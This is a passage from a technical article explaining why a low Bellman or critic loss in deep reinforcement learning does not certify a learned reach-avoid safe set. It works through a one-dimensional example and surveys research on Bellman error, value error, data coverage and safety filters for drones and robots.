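# Why a near-zero critic loss does not certify a learned safe set in deep reinforcement learning

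## What a safety critic learns and how its sign is used

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a score for what happens, and adjusts itself to score better. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks hold what the program has learned. One branch of the field uses these methods to find the states from which a controller for a drone or a car can still prevent an accident, whatever the wind or traffic does. A network called the critic learns to give every state a number. Engineers take a positive number to mean that the system can stay safe from that state, and zero or a negative number to mean that it cannot.

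Training reduces the critic loss, which measures how badly the critic violates an equation that the correct answer satisfies exactly. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) warned that deep reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal solution even when the critic loss is close to zero, so nobody can rely on the set of states that the critic marks as safe. They stated this in one sentence as common experience with such methods and did not set out to measure it. Their experiments are consistent with the warning, since about one in nine of the simulated drone races that they started inside their own learned set failed.

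The difficulty persists in later work. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes two control tasks in which a reinforcement learning baseline failed to recover a valid safe set. The paper proposes a competing method, so poor tuning of the baseline may explain some of the failure.

### States, disturbances and the reach-avoid set

Li and colleagues describe a system by a rule that turns one moment into the next:

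x′ = f(x, u, d)

The state x is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that fully describes the system at one time step, and x′ is the state one step later. The control u is what the controller chooses, such as an acceleration. The disturbance d is everything the controller does not choose, such as wind, errors in the model or another driver's moves. Both u and d have known limits. The analysis uses no probabilities for disturbances and instead assumes that d takes the worst value within its limits at every step.

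The constraint function c(x) is positive wherever the system satisfies the constraint, such as keeping enough distance from an obstacle. The target function r(x) is positive inside the region that the system should reach. The *reach-avoid set* contains every state from which some policy (a rule for choosing u from x), whatever the disturbance, brings the system into the target in finite time and keeps c positive at every step on the way. Some problems have no target and only require the system to satisfy the constraint forever.

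A state can satisfy the constraint now and still lie outside the safe set. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish states with no current violation from states from which no violation follows. A car heading towards a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h is in the first group but not the second.

Li and colleagues illustrate their method on a system with a single number as its state, small enough to work out by hand:

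x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5

The target is x < −1 and the constraint is x > −2. Near these values, r(x) = −(x + 1) and c(x) = x + 2. The factor 1.01 makes the system unstable because, without control or disturbance, any nonzero state moves 1 per cent further from zero at each step.

The target lies on the negative side, so the controller does best to push down as hard as it can, with u = −1. The worst disturbance pushes up with d = +0.5. Under this pair the rule becomes

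x′ = 1.01x − 0.005

and the state stands still where x = 1.01x − 0.005, which is at x = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the rule gives x′ − 0.5 = 1.01(x − 0.5). Each step thus stretches the distance from 0.5 by 1 per cent, on whichever side the state lies. Below 0.5 the state slides down towards the target, slowly at first: from x = 0 it needs 111 steps, from x = 0.49 it needs 504. Any milder disturbance only speeds the descent. Above 0.5 the state climbs away, and at exactly 0.5 the disturbance can hold it there for good. The controller has nothing stronger than u = −1 to try, so every state from 0.5 upward is lost.

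At the lower end, any state at or below −2 violates the constraint from the start. A trajectory coming from above cannot skip the interval between −2 and −1, because the next state after any state at or above −1 is at least −1.025. The true reach-avoid set is therefore the open interval (−2, 0.5), as Li and colleagues report.

This gives a fixed standard for judging a learned answer. The *learned safe set* is the set of states to which the critic gives a positive value. Suppose a critic is positive on (−2, 0.6). The states from 0.5 up to 0.6 are then *false-safe*: the critic marks them as safe although no control can bring them to the target against the worst disturbance. A critic that is positive only on (−2, 0.4) leaves out the states from 0.4 up to 0.5, which are *false-unsafe*. False-safe errors are more serious because they can lead to the loss of the vehicle, while false-unsafe errors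 only restrict its movement.

### The worst moment in place of the sum

Most reinforcement learning scores a trajectory by adding up rewards. The value of a state is the best total that a policy can collect from there, and it satisfies a Bellman equation, an equation that ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

V(x) = max_u [ reward(x, u) + γV(x′) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A discounted sum works well for a game score but poorly for safety, because high values at some steps can offset a failure at another. Suppose a car's clearance from the nearest obstacle, in metres, is 3, 2, −0.1, 4 and 5 over five steps. The car collides at the third step, but the undiscounted total is still 13.9.

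A *safety value function* keeps the smallest entry and ignores the rest. For a problem without target or disturbance, *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives its Bellman equation in a form equivalent to

V(x) = min{ c(x), max_u V(x′) }

The worst margin from now on is either the margin at this moment or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller, and the controller picks the best next state it can get. If the result is negative, the system will fail despite its best efforts. With a target, a disturbance and a discount factor, the equation of Li and colleagues is

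V(x) = max_u min_d min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γV(f(x, u, d)) } }

The inner maximum compares being in the target now with continuing. The constraint margin c(x) caps the outcome, so later success cannot make up for a violation. The disturbance comes after the control in the formula and may respond to it. In the running example, the state x = −1.2 is already inside the target, with r = 0.2 and c = 0.8, so its value is at least 0.2. Discounting changes the size of such values, but in this formulation the states with positive value are still exactly the reach-avoid set.

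Value functions of this kind come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that computes them by solving a differential equation on a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred points along each axis, two variables require ten thousand points and six require a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of such methods at six variables. The two-drone race in Li and colleagues' experiments has twelve state variables.

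Two obstacles kept reinforcement learning from being used for this task. First, its standard algorithms were designed for a payoff that adds up over time, which *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) called unsuitable for reasoning about safety. Second, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator in the safety equation is no longer a contraction without a discount factor. An operator is a contraction if applying it to any two functions shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a fixed factor. Repeatedly applying such an operator to any initial guess converges to the one function that solves the equation.

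Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already obtained a contraction from a discounted version of the problem. Fisac and colleagues carried the idea into reinforcement learning itself, checked the learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, and went on to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach from avoiding failure to reaching a target without failure. (They wrote the value function with the opposite sign, so that a negative value meant success.)

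Hsu and colleagues proved that their method converges when a table stores one value for every state and action of a finite problem. They said that the proof does not extend to deep neural networks, and they treated the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle". Much of the appeal of a low loss comes from the tabular case. Li and colleagues proved that their own operator is a contraction with factor γ, so only one bounded function solves their equation at every state. A critic with zero error everywhere would have to be that function, but a trained network has only a small average error at the sampled states.

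### How critic, actor and adversary learn

Solving the equation requires finding the best control and the worst disturbance at every state, which is infeasible for a large system. Li and colleagues use two more networks for this search. The *actor* proposes a control for each state, and the *adversary* proposes a disturbance in response. The critic takes a state, a control and a disturbance and returns a value. The learned value of a state, V_θ(x), is the critic's output when the control and disturbance come from the other two networks, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of all three.

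Training then goes round in turns over batches of sampled states. One update changes the actor so that the critic's value goes up. Another changes the adversary so that it goes down. A third changes the critic so that the two sides of the Bellman equation come closer together. The difference between the two sides at a state is the *Bellman error*, and the critic loss is its average square:

critic loss = average over sampled x of [ V_θ(x) − (right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with V_θ put in) ]²

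In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a critic and a "backup actor" for a humanoid robot that has to keep its limbs away from a person. Their training target uses the one action that the backup actor proposes, instead of minimising harm over all possible next actions. It takes the value of the next state from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The states come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

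The only facts about the robot in that comparison are the harm measured at the current state and which state comes next. The networks produce everything else. The true value function is unknown, so it does not appear in the loss. The loss measures how closely the critic's estimate matches its own estimate one step later, under the actor's current choices. Zhang and colleagues call the sign of their critic a practical estimate of safety rather than a formal certificate, citing discounting and approximation error.

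*Suboptimal convergence* means that training settles on a suboptimal actor, adversary or critic. The loss does not rule this out, because after the actor stops improving, the critic can keep adjusting until its predictions for a mediocre policy are consistent with each other.

### Where the sign is used

A safety critic is usually used in a *safety filter*, a layer between the task controller and the machine. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide the filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for switching or blending between the two. The simplest filter leaves the task controller in charge while the critic's value is positive and switches to the fallback otherwise. *ConDR* (2026) uses this rule with learned value functions on simulated aircraft that must avoid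 each other, on a group of vehicles, and on a quadrotor with 13 state variables. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies it to a robot hand, along with a variant that gradually adjusts the task controller's actions instead of overriding them.

The survey by Ganai and colleagues also covers drones in bounded wind, four-legged robots, race cars that drive by camera and simulated F16 jets. Li and colleagues flew two small drones through a gate, one overtaking the other, and simulated a car overtaking on a highway with oncoming traffic. Learned filters can do very well by ordinary standards. With one, Zhang and colleagues' humanoid stayed safe 99.95 per cent of the time in a walking task and kept 97 per cent of the task score it earned without a filter.

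The filter intervenes where the critic places the boundary, and a false-safe region shifts that boundary to a point where intervention no longer helps. In the running example, the overoptimistic critic is positive up to 0.6, so the filter does nothing when the task controller pushes the state up to 0.55. At 0.6 the fallback takes over with u = −1, but against d = +0.5 the next state is 0.601. The state keeps rising slightly, and the system never reaches the target. Wang and colleagues state that, in general, the filtered system remains safe if it starts inside a set where the fallback policy can actually keep it, and if the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor. An overoptimistic critic undermines the first condition, even if the software implements the second correctly.

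### From a low loss to safe behaviour

Treating a near-zero critic loss as proof that the learned safe set is correct relies on six claims, each of which requires the one before it and a further condition.

1. *The critic loss is near zero on the training data.* Training measures this claim and none of the others.

2. *The Bellman error is small at every state of the region that matters.* An average does not imply this. A critic that misses by 1 at one state in a thousand and is exact elsewhere has a mean squared error of 0.001, and the states it misses may be the ones at the boundary of the set.

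3. *The value error is small.* The value error is the difference between the critic and the true value function that it should approximate. The Bellman error compares the critic with itself one step later, and small mismatches can pile up over the 504 steps between x = 0.49 and the target.

4. *The value function in question is that of the optimal policy.* The critic learns from the actor's choices and may describe them perfectly while better choices exist. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that the safe set of a given policy is in general only a part of the largest possible one. A weak adversary causes the opposite mistake, since a policy that beats feeble disturbances looks safer than it is.

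5. *The sign is correct.* A small value error preserves the sign only where the true value is far enough from zero. In the running example the discounted value function of Li and colleagues is exactly zero at every state from 0.5 upward, because discounting shrinks a target that never arrives towards nothing. An error of +0.001 there is enough to make a state false-safe.

6. *The system behaves safely in operation.* Here the mathematics depends on the world. The rule f must describe the real machine, disturbances must stay within their limits, and the sensors must work. When Li and colleagues flew their drones from 50 starting states that they had certified, a few flights crashed because of a weak battery or because daylight disturbed the motion-capture cameras. They excluded those flights as outliers, and the remaining ones succeeded. That is reasonable as a test of the method, and it also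 shows the sort of event that no property of the critic covers.

The training loss measures how well an equation fits on average over samples. The guarantee people want covers every state in a region and every disturbance within the limits, so it requires a *certificate*, which is a check, separate from training, whose success implies a stated guarantee under stated assumptions. Wang and colleagues use the word for a function whose properties, if they hold, establish safety, in which case one must still show that they hold.

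In the running example, one line of algebra is enough to show that all states in (−2, 0.4) belong to the reach-avoid set. States below −1 are already in the target. From any state x between −1 and 0.4, the control u = −1 lowers the state by at least 0.005 − 0.01x in one step for any allowed disturbance, and this is never less than 0.001. The state therefore enters the target within 1,400 steps and cannot overshoot it. The argument covers infinitely many states at once and uses only the rule for x′ and the limits on u and d, without a critic or a loss.

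The same check fails at x = 0.6, where the guaranteed drop becomes a rise of 0.001. But a failed check alone does not prove that a state is unsafe. With the weaker control u = −0.6, the guaranteed drop is 0.001 − 0.01x, so the check fails at x = 0.3, even though u = −1 always reaches the target from there.

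## Low Bellman error and an accurate value function are different things

Suppose that nobody intends to improve the actor or the adversary any further. The critic then only has to predict what happens under these two fixed policies. Reinforcement learning researchers call this task policy evaluation. It has exactly one right answer, so one can measure how far a critic with a small Bellman error is from it. (A perfect prediction for a poor policy is a separate problem.)

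In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compared the Bellman error with the value error for ordinary sums of rewards and concluded that the Bellman error is a poor replacement. One reason is that value errors at successive states partly cancel inside the Bellman error. The other is that a finite data set usually lacks some transitions, and without them the Bellman equation has many solutions. Both reasons also apply to safety critics.

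### How value errors cancel

Let V be the true value function of the two fixed policies, and let Δ(x) = V_θ(x) − V(x) be the value error at state x. For a sum of rewards, the Bellman error is

ε(x) = V_θ(x) − [ reward(x) + γ E V_θ(x′) ]

where E takes the average over the possible next states. Putting V + Δ in place of V_θ gives

ε(x) = [ V(x) − reward(x) − γ E V(x′) ] + Δ(x) − γ E Δ(x′)

The bracket is zero because the true value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. What remains is

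ε(x) = Δ(x) − γ E Δ(x′)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bellman error as a difference of value errors at consecutive states. If a critic overestimates the values of a state and the next state by 1 each, the Bellman error is only 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two critics that are both off by exactly 1 at every state. One is always too high, while the other is too high or too low at random. The average absolute Bellman error is 0.01 for the first critic and 1 for the second. If the constant error grows to 100, its Bellman error rises to 1, matching the random critic's, although its value error is a hundred times larger. If the random errors are then ±1.99 instead of ±1, the critic that is off by 100 has about half the Bellman error of the critic that is off by 1.99.

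In control, a network's errors at successive states probably have the same sign in most cases, because the states are close together and a smooth network tends to make similar errors at similar inputs.

A safety critic has minima and maxima where the reward sum was, so the algebra needs a small change. With both policies fixed, the equation is V(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γV(x′) } }. Changing the entry γV(x′) by some amount changes the right-hand side by that amount or less, in the same direction. Therefore

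ε(x) = Δ(x) − kγΔ(x′), with k somewhere between 0 and 1

If the constraint margin c(x) or the target margin r(x) determines the value at a state, k is 0 and the Bellman error equals the value error, because the critic has to match a known number. If the value comes entirely from the next state, k is 1 and errors cancel as they do with rewards. The second case covers every state above −1 in the running example, including the boundary at 0.5.

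Suppose the critic in the running example is correct below 0.5 but gives the value 0.1 to every state from 0.5 upward, where the true value is zero. Fix the policies at u = −1 and d = +0.5, and let γ = 0.99. States from 0.5 upward never drop below 0.5, so the critic gives the next state 0.1 as well, and the Bellman error is 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.001. Below 0.5 the error is zero. The critic loss is therefore at most 10⁻⁶, even though every state from 0.5 upward is false-safe. The Bellman error also stays at or below 0.001 if the critic has no jump at 0.5 and instead rises in a straight line from the true value at 0.49 to the false value at 0.5.

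### How small errors add up

The identity also works in the other direction. Moving the second term across gives Δ(x) = ε(x) + γ E Δ(x′), and applying this again and again along a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on (without chance, to keep the notation short) gives

Δ(x₀) = ε(x₀) + γε(x₁) + γ²ε(x₂) + …

The value error at a state is the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that lie ahead of it. If each of them equals C, the sum is C/(1 − γ). From this Fujimoto and colleagues derive limits in both directions. If the largest absolute Bellman error over all states is C, then

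C/(1 + γ) ≤ largest absolute value error ≤ C/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the value error lies between about 0.5 and 100. Neither bound can be tightened in general. Shifting every value by the same constant reaches the upper bound in any problem. A system that alternates between two states, one overestimated and the other underestimated by the same amount, reaches the lower bound. The same bounds hold for the safety equation, since a factor k below 1 can only reduce the sum.

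The upper limit means that a Bellman error that is small at every state implies an accurate critic. But the factor 1/(1 − γ) can make the limit too loose to determine the sign of the value near the boundary. In the running example, no state has a value above 0.5, and discounting over the 504 steps from x = 0.49 to the target leaves 0.6 per cent of the value there, so the true value at x = 0.49 is at most about 0.003. A Bellman error of 0.001 permits a value error of 0.1, about thirty times as much, so the critic could have the wrong sign at that state. A discount factor closer to 1 shrinks distant successes less, but it also raises the multiplier, to 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

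### One missing transition

These limits require the Bellman error at every state that the policies can reach. Training uses a finite set of transitions, and Fujimoto and colleagues show with a system of two states how little has to be missing. The system moves from state s₀ to state s₁, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The data contain only the step from s₀ to s₁. Let the critic give s₀ any value C and give s₁ the value C/γ. The Bellman error at s₀ is then

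C − γ × C/γ = 0

The loss is exactly zero and the value error is C, which may be a million. Conversely, a critic that correctly gives s₀ the value zero but gives s₁ the value −C/γ has a Bellman error of C at the only state in the data. The paper also proves that whenever the policy can get from some transition in the data to a state-action pair outside the data, the Bellman equation restricted to the data does not have a unique solution.

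The running example allows the same construction with infinitely many states in the data. Suppose the training set contains every state from −2 up to 1, each with its successor, and nothing above 1 except the successors themselves. Let the critic be correct up to 0.5 and equal to

V_θ(x) = (x − 0.5)^p, with p ≈ 1.01

above it. One step stretches the distance from 0.5 by 1 per cent, so the critic's value grows by the factor 1.01^p, and p is the number for which 0.99 × 1.01^p equals 1. At x = 0.6 the critic's value is 0.0977. The next state is 0.601, where it is 0.0987, and 0.99 times that is 0.0977 again. The Bellman error is exactly zero at every state in the training set, and the critic declares all states between 0.5 and 1 safe.

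Only one bounded function satisfies the equation everywhere, so a bounded critic of this kind must violate it somewhere above 1, where there are no training samples. Each false value depends on a slightly larger false value at the next step, and the last one depends on states that training never checks.

### Why data run short near failure

Further training is less likely to fill such gaps in safety problems than in a video game, because a good safety method avoids the events from which the critic would learn where safety ends. As the actor improves, fewer new transitions near failure enter the replay buffer. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) states that the agent would ideally never visit a failure state. The method in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) had substantially fewer failures during learning than earlier methods, and the paper identifies queries to the critic outside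 its training data as a problem for future work.

The critic in *MESA* (2021) estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Its training target is 1 if the transition contains a violation, and otherwise the discounted risk estimate for the next state. If the data contain no violations, a critic that outputs zero for every state and action matches every target. Its loss is then exactly zero, even if some states and actions outside the data are dangerous.

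A graded margin, such as clearance in metres, helps somewhat because it reveals an obstacle before the crash. It doesn't help where the failure is still far away. In the running example, the constraint margin is at least 2.5 between 0.5 and 1, and it doesn't distinguish these lost states from good ones.

In a simulator, engineers can start episodes anywhere, including right beside the wall, and crashes do no damage. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits sampling in a simulator just as it limits grid methods. If each of the drone race's twelve variables is divided into only ten intervals, a replay buffer with a million transitions can cover at most one cell in a million.

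*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. This shifts its errors towards classifying safe states as unsafe, which is better than the reverse, but it also makes the critic inaccurate by design. A low loss does not show whether the overestimate is large enough.

### Measurements on simulated robots

Constructed examples don't show whether training actually finds such solutions. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The simulator is deterministic, so the error on a single transition is the Bellman error itself. The experimenters could also reset it to any state and run the policy for 1,000 steps to compute the true value almost exactly.

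The evaluated policy was trained for three million steps with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The data came from the same policy with noise levels from 0 to 0.5, and each data set held a million transitions. At noise level 0.3, for example, the behaviour policy chose a random action 30 per cent of the time and otherwise added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the evaluated policy's action. At level 0 the data are *on-policy*, meaning that the evaluated policy itself produced them, and at all other levels they are *off-policy*.

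Two training methods matter most here. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the critic on both sides of the Bellman equation to minimise the squared difference between them. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts the critic only on the left-hand side and takes the next state's value from a slowly updated copy of the critic. Their results at noise level 0.5 are below.

| Task | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
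|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On every task, the method with the far smaller Bellman error had the larger value error. On Humanoid, its Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller, but its value error was six times as large.

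The Bellman errors in the table are mean squares, while the value errors are average misses as a fraction of the average true value. Average true values ranged from about 389 to 1,382 across the tasks, so a value error of 0.63 means an average miss of at least 240 reward units. A mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 0.26, so the value miss is more than 800 times larger. With γ = 0.99, the average value error over on-policy data could be at most 100 times the average Bellman error, so cancellation along the policy's own trajectories cannot by itself explain the result.

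An engineer who watches only the loss can mistake a worsening value function for an improving one. When the Humanoid data went from on-policy to noise level 0.5, the Bellman error under residual minimisation fell from 1.11 to 0.07, but the value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

To separate the effect of errors cancelling from that of missing data, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single complete trajectory of 1,000 steps, with no relevant transitions missing. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. A critic trained directly on the rewards observed over the rest of the trajectory had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. On Hopper, the value error under residual minimisation was 77 times the Bellman error, not far from the theoretical limit of 100.

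Safety critics, such as the one that Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained for their humanoid, usually learn by a method like fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation is the better of the two methods, although in the MuJoCo study it diverged in several HalfCheetah runs, which the experimenters removed. Its advantage depends on how well the copy of the critic used to compute training targets generalises to next states missing from the data. But the loss it reduces was no more closely related to the value error than the Bellman error was.

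These results, from 2022, concern reward sums for fixed policies, and later papers have largely accepted them. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) repeats both reasons and cites an earlier finding that the residual is a poor guide in policy search unless the data match the states that the optimal policy visits. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) treats the weakness of the Bellman error as well known and drops the squared loss. It multiplies the residual by a range of test functions and requires each weighted average to be zero, which prevents positive and negative residuals in different regions from offsetting each other. The averages are still taken over observed transitions.

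The most substantial qualification comes from Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023). In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, they argue that researchers gave up on the Bellman error too early, and they prove that it limits the value error when the data cover every combination of state and action. If each combination makes up at least a share ψ of the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by (√ψ)(1 − γ). This limit can be very loose when some combinations are rare. With a Bellman error of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ψ of one in a million, it is 1,000.

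They also point out that many earlier studies measured the Bellman error badly. If chance affects the next state, the squared error on single transitions includes the variance of the outcome, which does not vanish even for a perfect critic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the true Bellman error cannot be estimated from such data without further assumptions. In the safety problem described earlier, the control and the disturbance together determine the next state, so the variance term disappears as long as the data include both, but it returns when the disturbance is not measured, as when a real drone flies in unmeasured wind.

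Zitovsky and colleagues remove the variance term by training a second network to predict the right-hand side of the equation. When they used this corrected error to choose among 100 critics for the Atari game Breakout, the choice scored 81 per cent of the way from the worst critic to the best, against 64 per cent with the uncorrected error. Bellman errors can therefore help to pick a good critic from a pool. However, the pool must already contain some critics with low error, and the method does not yet work for actor-critic training, which is how safety critics usually learn.

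### Average error and largest error

Even with complete data, the critic loss is an average. A loss of 0.0001 may come from an error of 0.01 at every sample or from an error of 1 at one sample in 10,000. In the running example, an error of 1 is twice the largest value of any state.

Such an error can spread to earlier states even if those states satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly. By the sum given above, a Bellman error of 1 at one state adds 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, to the value error of a state ten steps earlier, and about 0.37 to that of a state a hundred steps earlier, provided no constraint or target margin determines the value in between. If many trajectories pass through the same narrow place, such as the gate in the drone race, one bad sample there can make the critic misclassify all the states that lead to it.

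The same problem arises in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The counterpart of the Bellman error is the residual, the amount by which a candidate function violates the equation at a point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, constructed an equation for which a smooth function can have an arbitrarily small residual loss and match the required values at the final time exactly, yet be arbitrarily far from the true solution. Their proof covers losses that add up the p-th power of the residual, for p up to a quarter of the number of state variables. The usual squared loss has p = 2, so the result applies to it when there are at least eight state variables.

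In high dimensions, a region can be wide and still have almost no volume. A disc with a tenth of another's radius has 1 per cent of its area, but a twelve-dimensional ball with a tenth of another's radius has only a trillionth of its volume. Errors inside the smaller ball therefore hardly affect an average over the larger one.

In the same paper, Wang, Li and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these equations, a small loss does imply a close solution if the exponent p in the loss grows in proportion to the number of variables. In the limit, this means training on the largest residual instead of the average. Their algorithm searches for the points where the network violates the equation most and trains on them. On a control problem, this lowered the relative error from 3.47 to 0.27 per cent with 100 variables, and from 6.74 to 0.95 per cent with 250. Simply raising p did not work,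 as p = 16 gave an error of 113 per cent. A low loss of this type would therefore be good evidence of an accurate solution, but ordinary training fails to reach one.

Their equations describe random noise and accumulated costs. Safety value functions instead involve an opponent and the worst moment along a trajectory, so the theorems do not apply to them directly. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, partly addresses this gap for DeepReach, a method that trains a network on the differential equation for worst-case safety. He proved that if the *largest* violation of that equation goes to zero during training, so does the largest value error on any bounded region.

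The theorem assumes that the equation has a smooth solution, but safety value functions often have kinks where the best manoeuvre changes from left to right. The theorem also describes only a limit, so it doesn't bound the value error at a particular loss. Finally, the training program only approximates the largest violation, by taking the largest value among sampled points (65,000 per step in Hofgard's experiments), and the theorem assumes that this approximation can be made as accurate as necessary.

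His experiments still support changing the loss. In a standard problem with two aircraft on a possible collision course, a network trained for about 16 hours on an average loss was least accurate where the aircraft faced each other head-on. Five more minutes of training on the largest sampled violation visibly improved the estimated unsafe set there and reduced the maximum error.

Closing the remaining gap by sampling alone can take an impractical number of samples. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows this for the general task of learning an unknown function that a ReLU network can represent. To guarantee a given accuracy at every input, any training algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth and its number of input variables. The result does not rule out a guarantee for a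 particular critic whose weights and system are known, and methods that bound the residual over whole regions use that knowledge.

### What the Bellman error can still indicate

The Bellman error can still provide some information about the value error. For on-policy data, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the average absolute value error is at most the average absolute Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. They also found that the two errors move together among critics trained by the same method. For residual minimisation, the correlation on on-policy data was between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, after they removed the 30 per cent of critics with the highest Bellman errors, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks and only 0.11 on Humanoid. An engineer can therefore learn something by running one algorithm several times and comparing the critics' Bellman errors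 on fresh trajectories of the fixed policy.

The agreement is fragile. On data with noise level 0.1, the correlation for critics trained by residual minimisation became negative on all five tasks, between −0.46 and −0.83. On-policy averages also give little weight to states near the boundary of the safe set, because a cautious policy rarely visits them.

Another defence of the loss is that people measure it on the wrong data, since a critic's error on its training transitions may be low only because the network has memorised them. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, therefore measured the error on held-out transitions. They wanted to know why actor-critic training often gets worse when the networks make more updates per collected transition, and they compared runs with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates. They also replayed data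 from an earlier run in shuffled order, which showed that neither poor data collection nor a shifting data distribution explained the decline on its own.

For a simulated swimming fish, choosing the run with the lowest held-out error out of four gave an average performance rank of 1.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst), compared with 2.44 when choosing by training error. Over seven tasks, the average ranks were closer, at 1.61 and 1.70. Held-out error is therefore a useful warning of overfitting, though its advantage was modest overall. But the study ranked runs by the reward the policy earned, and a policy can earn a high reward even when its critic overestimates every value by the same amount.

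Held-out data from the same source cannot fix the two main weaknesses of Bellman error as a measure of value error. Fujimoto and colleagues already used held-out transitions in their comparison, and ranking the methods by Bellman error was still misleading. Both false critics from the running example would also pass a held-out test. The one that gives 0.1 to every lost state has a squared error of at most one in a million on any new sample, and the one with the exponent p has an error of exactly zero on any new sample up to x = 1.

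Fresh data from the current policy are a better test of the critic than a random portion of the old buffer. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) collects 5,000 new transitions for every 10,000 training transitions and divides the error on the new transitions by the error on the training transitions. A ratio near 1 means little overfitting, and a ratio well above 1 means the low training loss does not extend even to nearby data.

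Held-out error can rise for reasons other than memorisation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that it can rise while the training error falls, and attributes this to the slowly updated copy of the critic used to compute the training targets. Each update of the copy changes the targets everywhere, including at transitions that the critic has not yet learned to fit. In those experiments, larger networks had lower errors on both training and held-out data, whereas ordinary overfitting would make the held-out error rise with network size.

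## An accurate critic of a suboptimal policy

Suppose the critic has no value error, so at every state it gives exactly the value that the actor achieves against the adversary. The learned safe set can still be wrong, because a better controller might stay safe from states where this actor fails, and a stronger disturbance might defeat the actor where this adversary does not.

### Two Bellman equations

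If π(x) is the actor's control at x and φ(x) is the adversary's disturbance, the value function of this pair satisfies

V(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γV(f(x, π(x), φ(x))) } }

The reach-avoid set depends instead on the Bellman equation of Li and colleagues, which replaces π(x) and φ(x) with a maximum over all controls and a minimum over all disturbances. The true value function is the only bounded solution of this *optimality equation*. The equation of a fixed policy pair also has exactly one bounded solution, and Rao and colleagues proved the counterpart for a related equation about avoiding failure with finitely many states. Zero error at every state therefore determines the critic completely, but which value function the critic equals depends on the equation in the loss. The two solutions agree if the actor picks a best control and the adversary a worst disturbance at every state.

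With continuous actions, the exact maximum and minimum take a lot of computation. In the drone race, the controlled drone has three accelerations and the disturbance on its opponent has another three. Trying ten values for each would require a million evaluations of the critic at every sampled state.

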